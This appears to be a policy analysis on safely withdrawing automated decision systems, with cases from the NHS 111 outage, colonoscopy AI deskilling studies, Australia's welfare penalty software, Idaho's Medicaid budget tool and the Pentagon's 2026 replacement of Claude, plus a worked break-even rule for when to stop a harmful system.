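On these figures, the service was barely affected, and it answered a larger share of calls within a minute. But the outage also disrupted the data, and NHS England warned that many areas had missing or incomplete figures. Providers working on paper were presumably the least able to report, so the averages would overrepresent those that still had working computers. Cautious staff working without their usual software would be expected to refer more callers to ambulances and emergency centres, but the increases were very small, and the ambulance figure was the same in August 2021.

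The backlog formula does not work for calls like these, because callers don't wait for weeks. Someone who can't get through hangs up and goes to a family doctor or a hospital, or does nothing. The shortfall may then appear in another service's figures or not be recorded at all.

The paper records did form a backlog. In the fourth week Fay Wilson, a doctor who managed an urgent-care centre in the West Midlands, estimated that her team would need six months to enter "probably a few hundred thousand" records once Adastra returned, according to BBC's *Advanced cyber-attack*. Three times in two weeks she had to postpone all overnight home visits until the morning. Her centre also lacked the staff to notify patients' own doctors properly, which now had to be done manually. An NHS spokesperson said it had robust contingency plans in place. Those plans may well have covered the calls, but nobody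 seems to have planned for entering the records afterwards.

*Microsoft Centre of Excellence create emergency operating model for 111 service* (Digital Health and Care Wales, 2022) describes how staff in Wales emailed each call's details from one health board to another until a team built a temporary system from ordinary office software.

Advanced rebuilt its systems and reconnected its customers one at a time. Customers waited between 18 and 284 days, depending on the product, according to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025). The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, fined the company £3.08 million and found the harm to patients difficult to quantify. It quoted the head of one NHS trust, who reported that many staff had worked "considerably in excess of their contracted hours" to keep services going.

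### Outages as evidence about planned withdrawals

An outage is the closest thing to a full test of a fallback, and it exposes dependencies that nobody had listed. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review of attacks worldwide, describes a French hospital that cancelled operations because it could no longer verify that its instruments were sterile. Elsewhere, the loss of networked laboratory fridges limited the supply of blood products. When Ireland's health service was attacked, its backups held only basic patient data from the previous 7 to 15 days, which soon became useless, according to *A resilient workforce*. Departments that worked entirely on computers suffered most.

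A planned withdrawal would probably cause less immediate harm than an outage. In its outage, the NHS lost access to patient records as well as the software that guided its call handlers, whereas an agency that retires a triage algorithm can keep the records available to staff. It can also train staff beforehand and schedule the change for a quiet month.

An outage can make a manual fallback look better than it would be over a longer period. Wilson's staff volunteered for longer hours in an emergency that they expected to end. An agency that has permanently withdrawn a system can't rely on volunteered hours for a year, so it should calculate S from ordinary shifts. The providers got the same software back after the 2022 outage, so that outage cannot show whether a permanent paper service would have been acceptable.

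Some of the best evidence on deaths comes from the United States. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, matched ransomware attacks on hospitals with claims data from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. They focused on patients already in hospital when an attack began, because hospitals under attack turn ambulances away, which changes the mix of new patients. Normally about 3 in 100 hospitalised Medicare patients die in hospital, but during an attack about 4 in 100 did. The researchers estimated that attacks between 2016 and 2021 killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients.

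That estimate leaves out everyone with other insurance, so the full toll was presumably higher. The study is strong evidence that losing a hospital's information systems kills people. But ransomware can take away laboratory results, scans, medication records and communications at once, so the study is much weaker evidence about the effects of retiring a single decision tool while everything else keeps running.

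### Whether people can still do the work

Counting staff can overstate fallback capacity, because people lose skills they don't use. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mostly about industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Watching gives that person no practice, so an expert operator becomes an inexperienced one after some years. The machine also tends to fail when something unusual has happened and the job is harder than normal. Bainbridge added that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, which later operators would not have done. She also argued that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

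If this argument is right, an agency's ability to return the work to people shrinks for as long as the software works well. Arkansas's nurses had stopped setting hours only two years before the court's ban, but an agency that retires its software after fifteen years may employ nobody who has ever done the job.

The best-known medical evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one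 adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The centres were in a trial that switched the software on for some days and off for others, and the "after" figure comes from the days when it was off. The study therefore measured how the doctors worked unaided while they were still using AI regularly, not after they had lost it permanently.

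Critics offered other explanations for the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. The real increase was probably larger, because the researchers left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the software arrived. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. This is a good objection to the word "deskilling", but a missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient whether the doctor lost a skill or changed a habit.

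Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, who have more adenomas. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a paper on human judgement and AI, summarises two further criticisms. The study did not report how long doctors spent looking, and its secondary measures did not fall significantly. The second criticism is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main result, and narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. This is reassuring, though they were so rare that chance could have hidden a modest fall. In their reply to critics, the Polish researchers called their work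 "hypothesis-generating".

A later Norwegian trial came much closer to testing a withdrawal. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then after its removal. Yuichi Mori also worked on the earlier study. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which they could record without waiting for laboratory results.

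| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once people work without AI all the time. If so, any drop in skill after a withdrawal would be short-lived.

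The trial can't establish that, however. The software never improved the experienced doctors' results, so they may have ignored it, in which case they had little to lose when it was withdrawn. The inexperienced doctors did benefit from it, but they also gained experience during the trial, which could have masked a loss. Several of them performed only a few examinations in the last phase. For the experienced group, the statistical uncertainty still allows a fall of about five points. Most of the doctors also used the software for only around 100 examinations each, so the trial is weak evidence about a service that has depended on automation for a decade.

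Effort can fall much faster than skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which people solved fraction problems, some of them with an AI assistant for the first twelve. After losing the assistant, those people solved fewer problems and gave up more often than a control group that had never had one. Twelve problems is too short a time for people to forget how to do fractions. Part of the gap may have come from how participants were screened, which a second experiment addressed. Still, a manager should expect people to perform below their ability in the first days after a withdrawal.

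The usual proposal is for people to keep practising without the automated system. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. They also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately. They argue that doctors who get help spotting growths may put their attention to better use elsewhere, and that this becomes dangerous only if the hospital lets the unaided skill disappear.

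But the Polish doctors were already doing something similar. They performed 648 of their 1,382 later examinations without AI, and their detection rate on those still fell. If the fall was real, working without the software now and then is not enough, and doctors would need feedback on what they missed. Measuring unaided performance separately is also difficult. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 800 unaided examinations in each period compared. A hospital that performs 4,000 examinations a year and switches the AI off for one in ten would need two years to collect 800.

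## Stopping at once, in parts or after a delay

Training staff to work without a system takes months, and so does arranging spare capacity. A faulty system usually keeps running while its operator makes these preparations. The case for allowing this goes as follows:

1. The system harms people while it runs.
2. Stopping it harms people too, because nobody is ready to do its work.
3. Preparation reduces the harm of stopping.
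4. The operator should therefore prepare first and stop the system afterwards.

### What the argument for delay leaves out

Arkansas's frozen applications and the Dutch tax authority's five-year gap are good evidence that stopping a system can do harm. There is less evidence that preparation helps, because few agencies have prepared for a withdrawal and then measured how it went. Still, trained staff with a lawful procedure would very likely do better than Arkansas's nurses, who had no approved procedure.

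Even if its premises are true, the argument doesn't justify delaying a shutdown to prepare for it unless the preparation prevents more harm than the system does in the meantime. Spending a year preparing to avoid a week of confusion does more harm than good if the system wrongly cuts off somebody's income every day of that year. Instead of stopping everything now or later, the operator can often stop the part that hurts people and leave the rest running, an option the argument ignores.

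Critics of delay object that the harm continues while the agency prepares, and that it falls on people who gain nothing from the preparation. In Arkansas, a delay would have helped new applicants for home care at the expense of current recipients, whose hours the state was cutting. Stopping immediately helped the recipients at the applicants' expense, so the objection isn't enough to decide between the two. But it does give an agency that delays a strong reason to protect the people who remain exposed to harm.

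The legal objection is more serious. An agency has only the powers that the law gives it, so it can't permit itself to break the law when obeying would be inconvenient. If it could, legal limits would be weakest where officials had automated the most. The objection seems decisive when an agency decides on a delay by itself. It is much weaker when a court or a parliament decides, because either may have the authority to allow extra time and can attach conditions. It doesn't apply to a system that is lawful but inaccurate.

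Agencies can also avoid stopping a system by arguing that they depend on it. They often created that dependence themselves, by cutting staff or letting the manual procedure lapse, and outsiders can rarely check how hard a shutdown would be. If this argument were always accepted, an agency that had paid for a fallback would have to stop its system sooner than one that had not. Extra time also does not guarantee that an agency will prepare. Robodebt ran for four years despite early legal advice against its method.

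### A break-even rule

The missing comparison can be written as a simple rule. It is only an illustration, and it assumes that the replacement, once it is ready, does no harm. Stopping now is better when

r_on·L + C_prep > r_off·G + C_now

Here r_on is the harm per day with the system on, and r_off is the harm per day with it off and no replacement. L is the number of days that preparation takes, and G is the number of days without a replacement after an immediate stop. C_prep and C_now are the one-off costs of an orderly and an immediate stop.

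An agency that stops at once still has to build the replacement, so the time it spends without a system (G) is often about as long as the time the old one would have kept running during preparation (L). If G and L are equal and the one-off costs are too, the choice depends only on whether a day with the system on is worse than a day with it off, however long the preparation takes.

Both sides need the same unit. The two invented examples below use days on which someone wrongly goes without money.

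| | Penalty system | Eligibility system |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per day with the system on (r_on) | 56 | 600 |
| Preparation time (L) | 200 days | 60 days |
| One-off cost of preparing (C_prep) | 300 | 10,000 |
| **Total if the agency prepares first** | **11,500** | **46,000** |
| Harm per day with the system off (r_off) | 5 | 18,000 |
| Gap after an immediate stop (G) | 300 days | 30 days |
| One-off cost of stopping now (C_now) | 500 | 20,000 |
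| **Total if the agency stops now** | **2,000** | **560,000** |

The penalty system wrongly cancels two people's benefits a day, leaving each without money for 28 days. Turning it off takes no money from anyone. The figure of 5 allows for people who ignore the rules once there is no penalty. Stopping now is clearly better, even though the gap lasts 100 days longer than the preparation would have.

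The eligibility system belongs to the agency in the earlier backlog example, which receives 1,000 applications a day and can handle only 400 by hand. A 30-day gap caused 1,080,000 days of waiting. If half the applicants qualify, they spend 540,000 days without money they are owed, or 18,000 for each day of the gap. The software wrongly refuses 20 people a day, who each wait 30 days for an appeal to succeed. Each day it keeps running therefore adds only 600 days of waiting, so preparing first is much better.

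In these totals, 30 people who each wait a day count the same as one person who goes a month without money, which is surely wrong. But in the eligibility example, stopping now would be the better option only if a day without money after a wrongful refusal counted more than 15 times as much as a day in the queue.

The same example also supports the worry about dependence. On these numbers, the agency could spend more than 900 days preparing and still do less harm than by stopping now. If it had kept enough staff to handle 950 applications a day by hand, the harm from an immediate stop would be only about 34,000, and the agency should stop at once. The rule takes the agency's lack of preparation as given, so it is a poor guide to who is to blame.

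The rule's other weakness is that L is a forecast, usually made by the people who will do the work. A sensible agency would test the rule with L doubled and ask who will enforce the deadline.

### Australia's penalties for job seekers

The best recent test of the rule is the Targeted Compliance Framework, which Australia introduced in 2018 to penalise people on benefits who don't do enough to find work. Their "mutual obligations", as the government calls them, include attending appointments, applying for jobs and completing other tasks. About a million people have these obligations, according to the Antipoverty Centre, an advocacy group quoted in The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026). The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the rules and much of the software, while Services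 Australia pays the benefits.

Someone who misses a task without a valid reason can receive a demerit point. After five demerits, and two checks on whether the person can meet the requirements, the next failure costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. The third cancels the payment, and the person has to wait four weeks and apply again. Even on the lowest full rate in 2025, those four weeks mean a loss of $1,430.

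Until April 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel the payment of someone who persistently failed to meet their obligations without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then made this optional, and officials also had to consider whether the penalty suited the person's circumstances. For example, someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up the same afternoon might not deserve to lose a month's income.

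The software, which had not changed, still cancelled a person's payment as soon as an official recorded that the person had no reasonable excuse, and the officials did not consider the new question either. As a result, 964 people unlawfully lost their payments between April 2022 and July 2024, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

DEWR had developed the new law. Its policy staff thought the new wording would only reflect existing practice. They assumed the department's lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the legal effect of the wording. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet and discuss it, but accepted DEWR's assurance that no processes would change.

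### Ten months before the first pause

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024, nearly ten months after the first warning.

If the 964 cancellations were spread evenly, about 36 people a month lost their payments, or around 350 during the ten months, more than 100 of them after the draft advice arrived. Some would have lost their payments even if an official had properly considered their circumstances, so the number who should have kept them is lower, but nobody knows by how much.

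Under the rule, almost nothing weighed against pausing at once. A pause would not have taken money from any recipient, and the department spent the ten months on legal advice, not on preparing a replacement. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have acted on the first warning in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk. The rule suggests that it should have. Even if DEWR had thought there was just a one-in-four chance that the cancellations were unlawful, continuing for ten months would have meant about 90 expected unlawful cancellations.

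The Ombudsman was much firmer about the period after March 2024, concluding that the department had passed the risk to job seekers. Indigenous people were disproportionately affected. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026) quotes an Indigenous legal service as saying that 46% of the people who unlawfully lost their payments were Indigenous.

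### Stopping one penalty at a time

DEWR paused individual penalties over the course of a year as it found more problems, rather than switching off the whole framework. In the table, a payment suspension means the government holds back someone's benefit. The dates come from DEWR.

| Penalty | Paused | Position in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation for persistent failures | 4 July 2024 | Expected back in early 2027 |
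| Cancellation for not getting back in touch within four weeks of a payment suspension | 24 September 2024 | Resumed 26 October 2026 |
| Cancellation for losing a job through one's own actions | 5 March 2025 | Expected back in early 2027 |
| Payment reduction for persistent failures | 6 March 2025 | Expected back in early 2027 |
| Payment suspension for refusing work | 5 July 2025 | Resumed 26 October 2026 |
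| Cancellation for refusing work | 5 July 2025 | Expected back in early 2027 |

People receiving payments still had to agree a plan, look for jobs and attend appointments, and the government could still suspend their payments if they didn't. Garbutt-Young's headline, *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline*, therefore overstates the change. In August 2025, ACOSS, the welfare advocacy body, said the framework was still suspending hundreds of thousands of people's payments each quarter.

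Stopping a system in parts lets an agency remove the worst harm quickly, but the agency can easily miss other harms. After the July 2024 pause, the software wrongly cancelled another 45 people's payments under the separate rule about getting back in touch, which DEWR did not pause until September. In March 2025, when the department announced further pauses, ACOSS said the newly disclosed failures had affected over 10,000 people, more than ten times the number previously known.

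By then DEWR had hired Deloitte to examine the software. From December 2024 to June 2025, Deloitte checked whether the coded rules could be traced to law and policy. The review did not cover Services Australia's systems or the decisions people made, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025). Deloitte found that the software had become increasingly unstable and that its logic did not match the law. It could give no assurance about the decisions the software produced.

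Deloitte later had to correct citations in its review. Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025) says the corrections did not affect the findings. The errors are embarrassing because the review was about tracing rules to their sources, but the Ombudsman investigated separately and reached many of the same conclusions.

Deloitte's verdict is hard to reconcile with the decision to leave payment suspensions running. A suspension usually does less damage than a cancellation, because the person can end it by getting back in touch. But suspensions are far more common. If there were 200,000 in a quarter and 1% (an invented figure) were wrong, 2,000 people would wrongly have their payments held back, compared with about 107 unlawful cancellations a quarter before the first pause. DEWR says its secretary will immediately stop any decisions if there are reasonable concerns about their legality. That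 is a good policy for penalties, and Deloitte's report looks like a reason to apply it more widely.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), came out in December. It covered how the agencies were correcting the cancellations and how they supervised the outside employment providers that make many of the earlier decisions about job seekers. A review of software could easily miss that supervision, because a correctly programmed penalty can still start from a provider's bad decision. DEWR accepted the recommendations that applied to it, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025).

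### Why pausing was safe and restarting was slow

When DEWR disabled a penalty, ordinary payments went out as before. Nobody had to apply for anything, staff did not have to take over a queue of cases, and the department did not need to know exactly what was wrong with the software. If it had kept cancelling payments at the old rate until a lawful process was ready, about 1,100 more people would have lost their payments between July 2024 and early 2027.

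The government lost some of its power to make people comply. Whether this kept anyone out of work is unclear. Cassandra Goldie, who runs ACOSS, says that cancellations do nothing to help people find jobs, but she offers no figures. When DEWR's secretary, Simon Duggan, announced the restart, he offered no figures to show that they do help. He defended it as part of the department's duty to run the system as Parliament had enacted it (Duggan, 2026, *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*).

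DEWR could pause a penalty by blocking one outcome, but to restart it lawfully, the department had to get every earlier step right. Software can check that a person has failed three times, but because the word in the law is "may", someone must also consider whether a month without income is a reasonable response. That takes additional staff, training and a way to record the decision. The Point (2026) reported that in December 2025 the government announced $44 million to repair the framework, mostly for human decision-makers.

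The old software made this harder. Brookes's *‘Failure on top of failure’* describes crumbling technology and serious defects that the department had left unaddressed for years. In an unstable system, correcting one error can cause another elsewhere, so DEWR has been mapping and testing every process that might affect a payment.

The department was probably also under less pressure to restart the system. When an eligibility system stops, a growing number of people demand decisions, but few people complain when a system that cancels benefits stops. This gives a department with a lot to repair more time to do it. The long pause did little damage in this case, but the same lack of pressure would be a problem for a fraud check, where losses can grow unnoticed.

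### The restart in October 2026

In August 2026 Duggan gave nearly three months' notice that two penalties would return on 26 October if testing succeeded. He promised software changes, better guidance for decision-makers and additional safeguards. DEWR also trained the employment services and published fact sheets and diagrams explaining the process to participants. The penalties that require more human judgement would stay off until early 2027.

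Five organisations on DEWR's advisory group for the framework made a joint statement, which The Antipoverty Centre published on 19 October. They said DEWR had not shown how it would prevent unlawful decisions and had not answered most of their questions. They wanted the government to remove the whole framework, including payment suspensions, and pay back everyone it had wronged.

Their most practical objection was that people who need help with an unfair penalty routinely wait more than three hours on the national helpline. One of the two returning penalties cancels the benefits of people who fail to get back in touch within four weeks. People who can't resolve the problem with their employment service or get through to the helpline may therefore be penalised because of a staff shortage.

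A promised legal safeguard was also missing. The 2022 law required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules on matters such as fairness, privacy and freedom from bias in digital employment services. In August 2025 the Ombudsman found the delay, by then more than three years, unreasonable. DEWR consulted the public on a draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses when the penalties returned. The restart could easily have been made conditional on finishing these rules, and the case for waiting was strong because the pause was not harming recipients.

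Restarting in stages is sensible because staff can find mistakes before they affect everybody, but the order of the stages matters. The Dutch tax authority began with a few reports from its most reliable senders, which kept the volume low. DEWR seems to have begun with the penalties that needed the least human judgement, which are not the rarest ones. Before the pause, the government cancelled more than 80,000 payments in a single year under the returning rules, according to the joint statement. If it cancels that many again and just 1% are mistakes, 800 people will wrongly lose their income in one year, nearly as many as the 964 people, over 27 months, whose cases started the affair.

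The Antipoverty Centre (2026) objected in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* that the government could now cancel benefits without any human oversight. Duggan's mention of guidance for decision-makers suggests that people are involved, but he did not say that an official would review each cancellation before it took effect. Such a review for the first few months would have been a cheap precaution and given DEWR an error rate to publish, which would answer the advocates better than a fact sheet.

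### Court orders that soften a stop

An agency should not give itself extra time to break the law, but a court can sometimes allow it that time by ruling that something is unlawful and postponing when the ruling takes effect. In 1985 Canada's Supreme Court found that Manitoba's laws were invalid if they had been enacted only in English, as nearly all of them had been since 1890. Striking them down at once would have left the province almost without law, so the court kept them in force for as long as it took to translate them. Since 2022, judges in England and Wales have had an explicit power to quash an unlawful government decision from a later date.

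A court can also leave the system on but protect people from its results. The long-running case of *K.W. v. Armstrong*, in the US state of Idaho, illustrates the benefits and drawbacks of this approach.

Idaho's Medicaid programme for adults with developmental disabilities gives each person a yearly budget for care at home or in the community. An assessor records the person's needs. Software called the budget tool then starts from a fixed sum and adjusts it for each answer. For one woman in 2011, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation. After some further adjustments, the total set the limit for her care plan.

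In July 2011 Idaho sent out notices of lower budgets without properly explaining the cuts, and some of the people affected sued. In March 2012, with both sides' agreement, Judge B. Lynn Winmill ordered the state to restore the services the plaintiffs had received before July 2011. His *Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho) also barred new cuts until the state gave them adequate notice and a fair hearing. Two years later Winmill extended the protection to everyone in the programme, which restored about $16 million of assistance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge Halts Idaho Medicaid Cuts After ACLU Lawsuit* (2014).

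These earlier awards were an excellent fallback because the state had already approved and recorded them, and no nurse or official had to reassess anyone before payments could begin.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) held that the budget tool itself was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, in breach of the Constitution. The state had built the tool from only 733 of its initial 3,512 people's records because so many were faulty. It estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants inadequate budgets. People could once ask for a human review, which raised 62% of the budgets it reconsidered, but the state had since abolished it.

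Winmill told the state to work with the claimants' lawyers on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly, but he did not order the state to switch it off. Under a settlement approved in January 2017, Idaho agreed to replace the tool and could keep using it in the meantime. During this "Bridge Period", people could keep their earlier budget if it was higher than the new calculation. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* tells participants that their budget will stay at the highest level they have received since 1 July 2011.

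The settlement reduced r_on in the break-even rule for existing participants. The tool could still produce a figure that was too low, but that figure could no longer cut their existing budgets. The state paid the higher amount, which largely answers the complaint that delay passes the risk to the people a system harms. The protection was weaker for newcomers, who had no earlier budget to keep, and for people whose needs had grown.

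Arkansas might have avoided its freeze with a similar arrangement. Current recipients could have kept their old hours, and new applicants could have received the hours the algorithm allowed, while the state took a few months to adopt the rule properly. This would have protected the people the judge was most concerned about without shutting out everyone else, though it is unclear whether state law would have let him order it.

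The softer remedy has taken a long time in Idaho. The settlement aimed for a new tool by 2019. The state missed that target and then the June 2022 deadline that the court set in its place. It had chosen a replacement with the help of a group that included the claimants' lawyers, but the publisher refused to let participants see the manual. When the court ruled that participants must be able to see it in some cases, the publisher stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to start again.

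Federal officials had also asked the state to run the old and new assessments side by side while it received extra pandemic funding. The state thought this too burdensome and put off the new tool until after March 2024. In March 2025 Winmill held the state in contempt of court. He called the decision close because the state had made serious efforts, but said it could have asked him for more time instead of delaying without his approval. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) required the state to pay the claimants' lawyers for a year of monitoring.

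The claimants had asked Winmill to go further and let participants choose whether to have a calculated budget at all during the Bridge Period. He refused, partly because the state said setting this up would take as many hours as introducing a new tool. An agency that delays a shutdown can easily put so much effort into improving the interim arrangements that it never finishes the replacement.

Winmill admitted in the same decision that federal courts are not well suited to overseeing a settlement meant to reform a whole state department. He had already appointed an outside expert to help the two sides choose a tool. In September 2025, more than nine years after the old tool was ruled unconstitutional, Idaho was still holding public sessions on how to select a new one, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). Existing participants kept their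 earlier budgets throughout, which made the delay much less harmful to them but also gave the state less reason to hurry.

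## Removing a frontier AI model: Claude in US government systems

In 2026 the US Department of Defense set out to remove Anthropic's Claude in six months, during a war. Idaho has spent more than nine years trying to replace a much less general system, a tool that does one calculation. Claude is a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, which a company usually supplies to many users. One customer may use such a model for hundreds of different jobs, and usually can't repair it or build another.

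Anthropic's contracts barred the government from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Defense Department wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. The two sides failed to agree, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

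### What the military used Claude for

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to pass the Pentagon's checks for classified work, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Until early 2026 its model Claude was the only large language model (a system that reads and writes text) publicly known to run on classified networks. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told the magazine that staff used it more like a chatbot than an agent that acts on its own. It ran on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon.

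Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, a platform that the data company Palantir supplies to the US military for analysing intelligence and choosing targets. Capital Brief, citing The Washington Post, reported that Maven was identifying and prioritising targets in real time for the US campaign in Iran, even after the order to remove Claude. People made the final decisions, as with the Dutch fraud register, but a ranked list affects what they look at first.

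### A few days for a chatbot, six months for the Pentagon

Some civilian agencies stopped using Claude almost at once. Reuters reported that the State Department switched its in-house chatbot to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 within days. GPT-4.1 was nearly a year old by then, so diplomats probably got a weaker assistant. That is tolerable for a tool that drafts and summarises text for people who can do it themselves.

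Both the Pentagon and Anthropic wanted a gradual exit. Two weeks before the break, a senior official told Axios that cutting ties was possible but that "there'll have to be an orderly replacement" (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Hegseth then gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider (Bloomberg Government, *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was a priority that troops not lose important tools in the middle of major combat operations (Michigan Public, *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

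Anthropic later argued in court that the government was contradicting itself by calling Claude a security risk while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months. The argument has some merit, but the two positions can be reconciled. The department said it was worried partly that a supplier might in future restrict or block a use the military needed. That kind of risk can justify leaving a supplier without justifying an immediate exit. If officials had believed that Claude was giving them wrong targets in March, six more months of use would have been very hard to defend.

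### What has to change besides the model

Replacing the model itself is the easy part. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple, and the magazine said it takes minutes. Both models receive and return text, so a program that sends questions to one can usually send them to the other instead.

Prompts and workflows take longer to move to a new model. A prompt is the written instruction that tells a model what to do, and a workflow is a chain of such steps, often with other software between them. ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, citing Reuters, reported that Maven used several prompts and workflows that its developers had built with Claude. A prompt tuned to one model may work badly with another. The new model might, for example, put a date in a different format or add a polite sentence where the next program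 accepts only a number. Someone has to run each workflow on the new model, compare the results with the old ones and correct what breaks, and the Pentagon's technicians had to do this for each integration.

Any replacement model also has to pass strict security reviews before it can run on a classified system. Kahn described software changes in the Pentagon as "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Approval has little to do with how good the new model is, and money does not necessarily speed it up. It is also the easiest part of the replacement to prepare in advance, because a department can approve a second model while it is still happy with the first.

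Finally, people who have worked with a model for months learn where it makes mistakes and check those places. Kahn worried that after the switch, users would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

Replacing a model with an equally accurate one can still let more errors through, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a model summarises 1,000 intelligence reports and gets 50 wrong. An analyst has time to check 200 summaries, and she uses her experience to pick the kinds that the model tends to get wrong. She catches 40 of the 50 mistakes and misses 10. A new model also gets 50 wrong, but its mistakes are spread evenly over all 1,000 reports. Her 200 checks now catch only 10 mistakes and miss 40, so four times as many errors reach the people who rely on her. Even if the new model made only 30 mistakes, she would miss 24, compared with 10 under the old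 model.

Tests that compare the two models' accuracy would not detect this problem, since it comes from the match between the model and the person checking it. An agency could reduce it by having staff check a random sample of the new model's work in the first weeks, until they know its weaknesses. The experienced users who built the most elaborate workflows have the most to relearn. (Some may also have lost practice at doing the work without any model, but with a replacement in place that matters less.)

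Kahn spoke in the first days of the phase-out, so her account is an informed forecast. It fits later events reasonably well, though the public record contains only the dates.

### The last tenth

| Date in 2026 | Reported position |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth allows six months for the handover |
| 6 March | The department's chief information officer orders removal within 180 days |
| June | The department is testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models as replacements on classified systems |
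| 26 August | The department has removed 90% of Anthropic's products |
| 10 September | About 90% of the work on classified systems has moved |
| Early October | Officials confirm that the department has stopped using Anthropic's products |

The order of 6 March asked for removal "as soon as practical", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Its 180 days ran out on 2 September, so the department finished about a month late. Replacements were still in testing in June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), so a month is a small overrun for a wartime change of this size. Idaho and the Dutch tax authority fared worse.

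Progress seems to have slowed near the end. *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября*, a Russian news report from BFM.ru, gave the figure as 90% on 26 August. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations with Anthropic, gave the same figure on 10 September (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The two numbers may count different things, or officials may just have repeated a round one. But one would expect progress to slow, because technicians can move the simple uses first and leave the complicated ones for last, which makes the share of workloads moved a poor guide to the share of effort left.

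An organisation also has to find every copy of a model before it can say the model is gone. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to search their systems for Anthropic's products and remove them by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). This is harder than checking a list of contracts because other companies, including Microsoft, offer Claude through their own products, so a contractor may be using it without ever having dealt with Anthropic.

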